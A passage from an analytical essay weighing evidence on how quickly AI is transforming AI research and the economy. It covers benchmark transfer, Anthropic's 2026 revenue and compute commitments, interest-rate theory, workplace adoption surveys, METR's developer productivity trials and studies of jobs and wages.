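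Narayanan makes the same point more broadly. Commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much work its staff delegate to AI, he wrote that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cited software companies, many of which now use AI to write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. He also expects a problem he calls the "production-progress paradox". Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

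METR's result is evidence against part of this argument. METR measured how fast the models improved, a much closer measure of progress than the amount of code, and found a doubling. Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores aren't progress either. That objection would be reasonable against claims about AI's usefulness to lawyers, but it would be harder to sustain for AI research, where better models are the product.

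The surgeon argument has therefore held up worse in the laboratories than either camp expected in 2025. Removing one bottleneck did expose others, so tenfold labour did not bring tenfold progress, but progress still doubled. Whether it will keep accelerating is much less certain. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

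### Narayanan's tests at the end of 2026

Skills learned on benchmarks still transfer poorly to messy work, even inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The comparison used the length of task that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate, as in METR's tests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. So when benchmarks suggest that AI can do a task that would take a person a 40-hour week, it could really be trusted with about an hour's work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October.

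AI hasn't met the transfer test, and Naam's comparison is the best current evidence for a speed limit. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in researchers' output, unless researchers have become very good at dividing their work into hour-long tasks. The companies' tasks may be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length because they depend on knowledge that only the staff have, but acquiring such knowledge is what Narayanan means by learning inside real organisations.

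Nobody has publicly shown the agent he said would convince him, one that is reliable but too expensive to be worth using. The closest example is probably the freelance test, in which the best agent could spend $150 on each project and still failed at five out of six. Extra computing power has improved agents a lot, but it hasn't yet made them dependable at ordinary errands.

AI companies widely defer to AI in coding, but hardly at all in the way Cotra described. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), AI writes over 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent of code changes go through with little human involvement. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at zero. There is no public evidence that AI systems lead teams of people, approve purchases or move large sums at either company.

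Narayanan and Kapoor added in a footnote to the joint article that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if companies achieved recursive self-improvement. AISI uses that term for AI research that needs no human intervention, and by that definition it hasn't happened.

The result of the deference test could change soonest. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Anthropic's staff would know about this before anyone outside the company. Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supports requiring companies to disclose such information, and in the joint article both camps asked governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

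## What revenue, investment and interest rates imply about the lag

Outsiders can see far more of Anthropic's finances than of its research. In October 2026 the company published detailed accounts, as American law requires before a public share sale. The accounts show what customers pay for AI now, and how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy because it expects them to pay more later. Interest rates on government bonds offer a broader test, because investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon should, on the usual theory, demand higher rates.

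### One fast curve behind another

Amodei told Patel that he expects AI's capability to rise exponentially and its spread through the economy to follow on a second, later exponential. He thinks AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, since even Claude Code has to pass legal review at large companies. He disagrees both with people who think the spread will take forever and with people who expect AI to improve itself and surround the sun with power stations almost at once, though he admitted the latter was a caricature. He guessed that the economy might grow 10 to 20 percent a year as a result, and worried that Silicon Valley might grow at 50 percent while growth in most other places hardly sped up. He would add another year or two for robots.

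When a curve rises this steeply, even a short lag greatly reduces sales. If the value of the work AI could do grows tenfold a year, customers who are one year behind buy only a tenth of what they could use, and those two years behind buy a hundredth. Annual sales of $10 billion could therefore mean that AI could do $100 billion of work a year and customers are a year behind, or that it could do $10 billion and they aren't behind at all. This is why Amodei and Patel can look at the same sales and disagree about how much of the shortfall is due to slow adoption.

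### What customers pay

Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence for the second curve. It had grown about tenfold in each of three years, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

| Date | Anthropic's annual rate of revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $100 million |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | More than $65 billion |
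| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion |

The May figure comes from Fortune (2026), the July figure from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the last two from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026). According to Ehsan, the company multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, so one strong month can inflate the figure. Revenue in the September quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

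Revenue rose eight- or ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. If it grows 14 percent in both November and December, as it did in October, it will end the year at about $105 billion, making this the fourth year of tenfold growth. But most of the growth came before the summer. Since May, revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year, so the slowdown Amodei predicted has probably arrived, even if the annual total doesn't show it.

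*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the weak summer mostly to Anthropic's products. Users disliked several of its models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again by the end of the year. If he is right, the slowdown is poor evidence about adoption, because a customer who switches to OpenAI is still using AI. Some of Anthropic's earlier growth may likewise have come from rivals' customers rather than from the spread of AI.

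Still, the growth was spread across many customers. The number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, about the same twelvefold increase as in quarterly revenue. About 250 of them paid at least $10 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the US alone has around 20,000 firms with 500 or more employees.

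Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth its price, and the evidence is better than usual here because few of them are locked into contracts that could keep them paying for something useless. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

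Revenue can't show that output or productivity has risen. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 million and serves its own customers exactly as before, Anthropic's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount. GDP rises only if the bank produces more, or frees workers and equipment that someone else puts to use. Many firms may also be paying to experiment. But revenue can also understate the benefit, since a firm might pay $1 million for work worth $5 million. Even benefits worth five times revenue would be small so far, since $81 billion is less than 0.2 percent of Patel's figure for the world's wages.

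Amodei forecast a lag between the arrival of the "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue for AI companies. By his own account, the geniuses hadn't arrived in February, so current revenue can't measure that lag. It only shows how quickly customers adopt weaker AI. In his slow scenario, the industry would earn the low hundreds of billions in 2028, the year the geniuses appear, and trillions by 2030. Anthropic alone could reach $1 trillion by the end of 2029 if its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, which is slower than it has grown so far. The revenue he predicts could therefore appear on time without the geniuses, in which case it wouldn't show how fast anyone would adopt them.

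### How much computing power to order

Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei expected the geniuses within a few years. Amodei answered that Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year. If that grew tenfold annually, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But building or reserving data centres takes a year or two, so Anthropic would have to order the capacity for 2027 long before it knew whether it would have enough customers. Ordering enough to match the forecast would cost $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.

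| What happens to revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Annual shortfall against the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Grows tenfold, then eightfold | $100 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Grows fivefold each year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Grows tenfold, but starts a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

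Amodei said that even with $800 billion in revenue, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore orders enough compute for hundreds of billions in revenue and accepts that he may have to turn customers away.

The example leaves out profit margins, which he described separately with made-up round numbers. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, uses half of it for research, and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half, for a profit of $50 billion. If sales are a third lower than expected, at $100 billion, the profit disappears. When sales are growing tenfold a year, a two-month delay is enough to put them a third below forecast, so the difference between a one-year and a two-year lag matters a great deal to such a company.

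Amodei concludes that AI companies make profits when they have underestimated demand and losses when they have overestimated it. Anthropic's 2026 results fit this. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter, when growth slowed. If customers don't appear, a company can shift spare capacity to research, but it still has to pay for that capacity.

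Bankruptcy would be a little less certain than he suggested. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and the company raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together those sums would pay a trillion-dollar annual bill for about two and a half months. The company could also resell capacity to its rivals, unless demand from their customers was late too.

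Anthropic has been much more cautious in its actual orders, though they are still large. By the end of September it had made commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and supporting infrastructure. Some of the contracts require payment even for unused capacity. By contrast, Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June.

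The timing of the payments is more informative than the total. About $71 billion is due in the first 12 months, which is less than Anthropic's current annual revenue. About $381 billion more is due by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If revenue grew by about 45 percent and then stopped growing, it could cover those payments, but not salaries and other costs. These figures are minimums rather than a forecast, because the company can sign more contracts later. Still, Anthropic could survive a lag of several years with these commitments, but not with a trillion-dollar order.

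In the interview, Amodei said he was less certain about adoption than about the technology, and he estimated the lag at one year to, at a stretch, five. But in one of his examples, a company is ruined because it ordered for mid-2027 and the geniuses arrived in mid-2028, which is a delay in capability, not adoption. We can infer from cautious orders that he doesn't know when the revenue will come, but not how much of his doubt is about the AI and how much is about the customers.

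### Whether the caution fits short timelines

Patel suspected that Amodei was acting like someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Patel said he would happily spend $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use the geniuses, he said, they could start their own companies, and an AI company could always put them to work on AI research. Amodei replied that the world couldn't produce that much computing power by 2027, and asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would gain much over spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor spent $1 trillion. Amodei returned to the risk of buying a year too early.

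The threat of bankruptcy is a good answer, because a manager who gives the fast outcome a 70 percent chance still has reason to refuse an order that would destroy the company in the other 30 percent. Anthropic also has to order only a year or two ahead, so its contracts are better evidence of what it expects for 2027 and 2028 than for 2030. Caution has also looked justified so far. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its pace since May, it would reach $300 to $400 billion by the end of 2027, far too little to pay a trillion-dollar bill.

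But Patel's suspicion does rule out Amodei being nearly sure that the geniuses will arrive within two years while also believing that they will find profitable work immediately. If he held both beliefs, Anthropic would order much more than this. He has real doubts about the date, or about how soon the geniuses would earn money, and probably about both. Fortune quotes him as saying, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center."

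He gave a different defense of the industry as a whole. He estimated that AI companies would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that the amount would triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 to $4.5 trillion a year, which he said was exactly the spending Patel would predict. But most of that is extrapolation, since nobody had ordered 300 gigawatts, which is about 60 percent of average US electricity use. The orders companies have placed are better evidence of what they believe, and Anthropic's are consistent with anything from a short lag to one of several years.

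AI investment is also weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan notes that some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Cowen drew his evidence from investors with no special connection to AI. In 2024 he told Patel that real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and that investors therefore did not expect very rapid growth. He thought this supported his own forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth.

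Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the economics behind this argument. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and would rather borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. The simplest version is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

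real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption ÷ willingness to shift spending over time)

If impatience is 1 percent and willingness is 1, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, close to what rich countries pay. Growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent, and Amodei's 10 to 20 percent would imply 11 to 21 percent. Fear that AI will kill everyone should also raise rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High rates therefore couldn't show whether people expect rapid growth or extinction, but low rates should be evidence that they expect neither.

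In the online post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year interest rates that either transformative AI is far away or markets are badly wrong. They later tested the link between growth and rates using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But those forecasts differ by only a few percentage points, so the evidence can't show how rates would respond if people expected 30 percent growth.

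At the end of 2025, the US government was paying about 2 percent above inflation on ten-year bonds and a little over 2.5 percent on thirty-year bonds. Ten-year real rates had been about minus 1 percent in late 2021, but most of the increase came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A further rise wouldn't necessarily mean investors expected explosive growth either, since companies borrowing to build data centres could also push rates up by competing for savings.

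Rates like these are weaker evidence than Cowen suggests, because they could stay much the same even if investors thought explosive growth quite possible. For example, the same formula can be applied to a case where consumption either grows by 1 percent a year for 30 years, or does so for five years and then grows by 15 percent a year.

| Chance investors give to explosive growth | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
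|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 13.7% |

As investors come to see explosive growth as more likely, the interest rate rises slowly at first, because people buy bonds mainly for the future in which they will need the money. If growth explodes, they will be rich anyway and the bond will hardly matter to them. Normal rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain. But we can't tell from rates whether investors see a 10 percent chance or none, because a 10 percent chance would raise rates by only about a third of a percentage point, and many other things move them that much.

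### Reasons the theory might fail

The argument assumes that an extra dollar will be worth less to people once they are richer. Nicholas Decker, an economist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth also brings better things to buy. If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, they might save more now to afford it, and rates would fall. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could break the link between expected growth and higher rates. Envy could also break it, because people who care only about how they compare with their neighbours have no reason to save less when growth enriches everyone equally.

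Uncertainty about who will benefit could also push rates down. A worker who expects AI to take over most jobs has a strong reason to save, whatever happens to average income. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. This is a serious problem for Cowen's argument, because 11 percent growth is within Amodei's range and, in Maresca's model, would not show up as higher bond yields.

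Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked for direct evidence that bond investors react to AI. They tracked US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released new models. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. By the standard theory, the releases made investors expect slower growth or think limitless abundance and extinction less likely. That would be a strange response to improving AI, unless the models were worse than investors had expected.

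Coincidence may explain much of the fall in yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. Three more of the releases came in November and December 2023, when yields were falling sharply because inflation had eased. Andrews and Farboodi found that random dates seldom showed such a large fall for longer-term bonds. But with only 15 events, a few unlucky dates can greatly affect the average.

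Share prices are harder still to interpret. Faster growth should raise future profits, but if it also raises interest rates, investors will discount those profits more heavily. Chow and his co-authors show that share prices could therefore rise or fall. An individual company's share price is better evidence of what investors expect that company to earn. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, on a day when the main US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

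By a rough calculation, investors who pay that much must expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $550 billion in 2030, nearly seven times the current rate. This assumes that they want a return of 12 percent a year, and that they think Anthropic will by then keep a quarter of its revenue as profit and be worth 20 times that profit. Such fast adoption would be hard to reconcile with a lag of decades before AI earns much money. But $550 billion would be less than 2 percent of US GDP, so investors can agree with much of what Amodei says about revenue and still expect the ordinary economic growth that Cowen expects.

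## What adoption and productivity measurements show

Share prices reflect what investors expect AI to do, but researchers have also measured what it already does at work. They have counted how many people use it and for how many hours, timed people on real tasks, and tracked jobs, wages and national output. A big effect on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a big effect on the next, because people can use a tool without working faster, and can work faster without their employer selling more.

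### Many users, few hours

Each quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 people in the United States aged 18 to 64 online about their use of AI, and weight the answers to match the population. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives their latest results. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024.

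Other surveys give higher or lower figures, mostly because their questions differ. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a household survey covering 11 tasks, including writing, coding and searching for technical help.

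| What the survey counts | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | March 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Employees who use AI at work at all | 50% | February 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI daily or weekly | 28% | February 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
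| Work hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |

People who expect AI to spread fast cite the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours of use, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Both measures are accurate, but hours of use reflect economic impact more closely, and those hours are still low.

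AI use at work has grown more because a larger share of workers use it than because each user spends more time with it. If everyone who got help from AI in a given week counts as a user, the average user spent about 16 percent of working time with it, or 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024 gives 5.8 hours. The share of workers using AI grew by 39 percent in under two years, while the time each user spent with it grew by only about 10 percent. Narayanan had guessed that users would go from three hours a week to five by 2027. On this measure his starting point was too low, but he was right to expect individual habits to change slowly.

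The time saved per hour of AI use has not grown. Workers reported in late 2024 that AI had saved 1.6 percent of all hours while helping with 4.1 percent of them, so an hour of work with AI would have taken about 83 minutes without it. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 81 minutes. This counts against the expectation that better models automatically bring bigger gains, because the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2024. The gain may not have grown because newer users are less skilled, or because people are trying AI on harder work. All these savings are workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

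In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Over four rounds of the survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 employed people which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those regularly involved generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI. But no task had an adoption rate above 70 percent among the workers who did it, and for most tasks the rate was below half.

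This is some of the best evidence for a real adoption lag. Patel argues that firms would use more AI if it could do the work. But if two people do the same task and could buy the same model, the model's ability can't explain why only one of them uses it. Differences in the task may explain part of the gap, since "prepare reports" covers very different reports. Still, Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others. They also found that clerical workers use it less than researchers had predicted from their work. They suggest that some clerical workers lack the technical skills, or face rules about compliance and private data. Workers with more autonomy use it more than predicted.

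If workers have to learn to use AI only once and can then apply it widely, they should keep using it more even if the models stop improving. The survey can't show how long that would take. It also provides little evidence about an AI that could do a whole job, since workers wouldn't each have to learn to use it.

### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau also surveys businesses. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the bureau's figure for AI adoption at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025, when about 41 percent of workers in Bick and his co-authors' survey were using generative AI for their jobs. The figures differ partly because the bureau counts each firm equally, regardless of size, and most firms are small. If a company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't, only 10 percent of the firms have adopted it, but that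 company employs 91 percent of the workers. Employees also use chatbots without their managers' knowledge, which widens the gap.

In late 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function. A firm that only writes advertisements with AI now counts as a user, so the new figure is not comparable with earlier ones. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. If it kept growing that fast from 18 percent, it would pass half at the end of 2027, though growth usually slows well before then.

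Firms can use AI without benefiting from it. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February 2026 reports a survey of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Roughly nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all.

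The nine-in-ten figure that sceptics often quote is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is consistent with a small productivity gain as well as with none. If AI saves about 2 percent of working hours, a typical firm would be at most about 2 percent more productive, and few executives could distinguish that from the effects of everything else that changed in three years. The figure does rule out the large gains that some AI companies advertise, at least for most firms and for the AI they were using by early 2026.

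### The METR trial

METR's trial with programmers, which Patel raised with Amodei, is the strongest reason to distrust workers' estimates of the time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards.

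The developers listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, but didn't require them to use it. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't look more productive merely by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

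Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Economists expected a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI, but afterwards the developers thought it had taken about 80.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their own code so well that they had little to gain from help, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. The projects were large and complex, much of the AI's output wasn't good enough to keep, and the developers were too optimistic about when to use it. The AI's lack of unwritten knowledge is also the problem in Patel's story about the biologist and her slides. The result is much weaker evidence about beginners or people starting a new program, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere.

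Here people took up a tool before it was useful to them, whereas the usual account of slow adoption is that people are slow to take up a useful tool. Survey figures on use can therefore overstate AI's economic effect as well as understate its potential, and workers who say that AI saves them two hours a week may actually be losing time.

Patel slightly misdescribed the trial to Amodei, saying that the developers' merged output had fallen by 20 percent, whereas METR had measured the time per task. But he reasonably asked how Amodei could know that Anthropic's staff weren't fooling themselves too. Amodei replied that the company sees the results every few months, when it launches a model. Patel pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept trading places at the top, and asked why the company with the best coding model didn't pull away from the others if AI tools made such a difference.

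Amodei answered that the effect had only just become large enough to matter. He said the earlier speed-up of 5 percent "doesn't register" among everything else that affects a company's progress, whereas 15 to 20 percent was beginning to. He expected the speed-up to snowball, and said rivals were using Anthropic's models too. His account is consistent, but model launches are poor evidence for it, because a company also launches better models when it buys more chips or hires more people. His figure is more persuasive than his argument, because someone carried away by a feeling of productivity would probably have claimed more than 20 percent.

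### What METR has found since

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Tools | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
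| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

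The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, gives some support for this. The speed-up was 6 percent across all tasks but 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That suggests developers were better at predicting where AI helps than they were in the first trial. The reanalysis doesn't measure how much AI would have helped with the tasks they never submitted.

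Some later accounts misreport this follow-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the estimate for the original developers stayed essentially unchanged, but in METR's figures it went from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 that tried to separate speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is small if the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR (2026) prefers the questions about value.

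Even those answers are probably too high. The median respondent thought, in retrospect, that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the experienced developers METR was timing around then were slower with AI. METR's own staff, who know that result best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

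In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR avoided the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Some got Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and others got Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

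That is a large gain from four months of progress in the models, and nobody had to reorganise anything to get it. But the task was ideal for AI, since participants could immediately measure whether a change had made the program faster. No group worked without AI, so METR can't say how much either model helps compared with none. Multiplying the 1.8 by an earlier estimate wouldn't give a meaningful total, because that estimate came from different people doing different work.

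As for Amodei's claim about his own company, METR's autumn assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that METR thought causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. That view fits Amodei's statement to Patel that AI's contribution had been small until recently. The contribution then grew faster than he had suggested. He had imagined it rising from 10 percent to 20, 25 and 40 percent, but METR's central estimates for October imply a figure closer to 80 percent.

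### From code to finished software

Patel also asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" is if these tools are so good. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang comes close to answering this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, but started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. They put more apps in the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

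Output nearly tripled at the first step. Releases, the last step that developers control, rose by about 30 percent, and customers' use of the apps may not have risen at all. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do after the code is written. Narayanan and Cowen predict this pattern, and the study is better evidence for it than any analogy with electricity. However, a 30 percent rise in releases is large for a technology this new, and downloads may lag behind releases or may be limited by how much time people have for apps.

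The extra code also creates problems. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. A firm that measured only code output would therefore overestimate how well it was doing.

Kwa (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's code. The company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had on average between 2021 and 2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher can do. The Faros data are a reason to doubt that quality has held up, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic may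 also turn more of its added code into useful results than other companies do, because its researchers use their experiments themselves and don't have to persuade anyone else to adopt them.

### Jobs and wages

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) examines how AI chatbots affected pay in Denmark, where the government records every worker's earnings and hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and programmers. They linked the answers to the government records and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

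"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations studied, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 percent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, but hardly any of that saving led to higher pay. Chatbots also created new work that took up some of the time saved. Teachers, for example, had to check whether students had written their essays with ChatGPT.

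This result supports the view that AI's impact is slow, and it is much more reliable than a survey of opinions. But Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and late 2024, before most of them could have used an agent. Danish unions and employers also set much of the country's pay in multi-year agreements, so wages would be among the last things to change. And if a worker produced 3 percent more for the same pay, the gain would go to the employer and wouldn't appear in these records.

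People who expect rapid disruption cite American payroll data instead. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. An updated version later that year put the fall at 16 percent. Pay hardly changed, and older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall remained when the economists compared workers within the same firm, so struggling technology companies don't fully explain it.

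The two studies can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 are about a tenth of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 16 percent fall in employment among that fifth removes only about 0.3 percent of all jobs. That could be very hard on new graduates without showing up in national figures. It also makes sense that AI would affect hiring first, because a firm can leave a junior post empty without redesigning anyone else's work.

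Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Employment of young programmers began falling soon after ChatGPT's release, when it was still poor at programming. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm doesn't fully rule out these other causes, since a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first.

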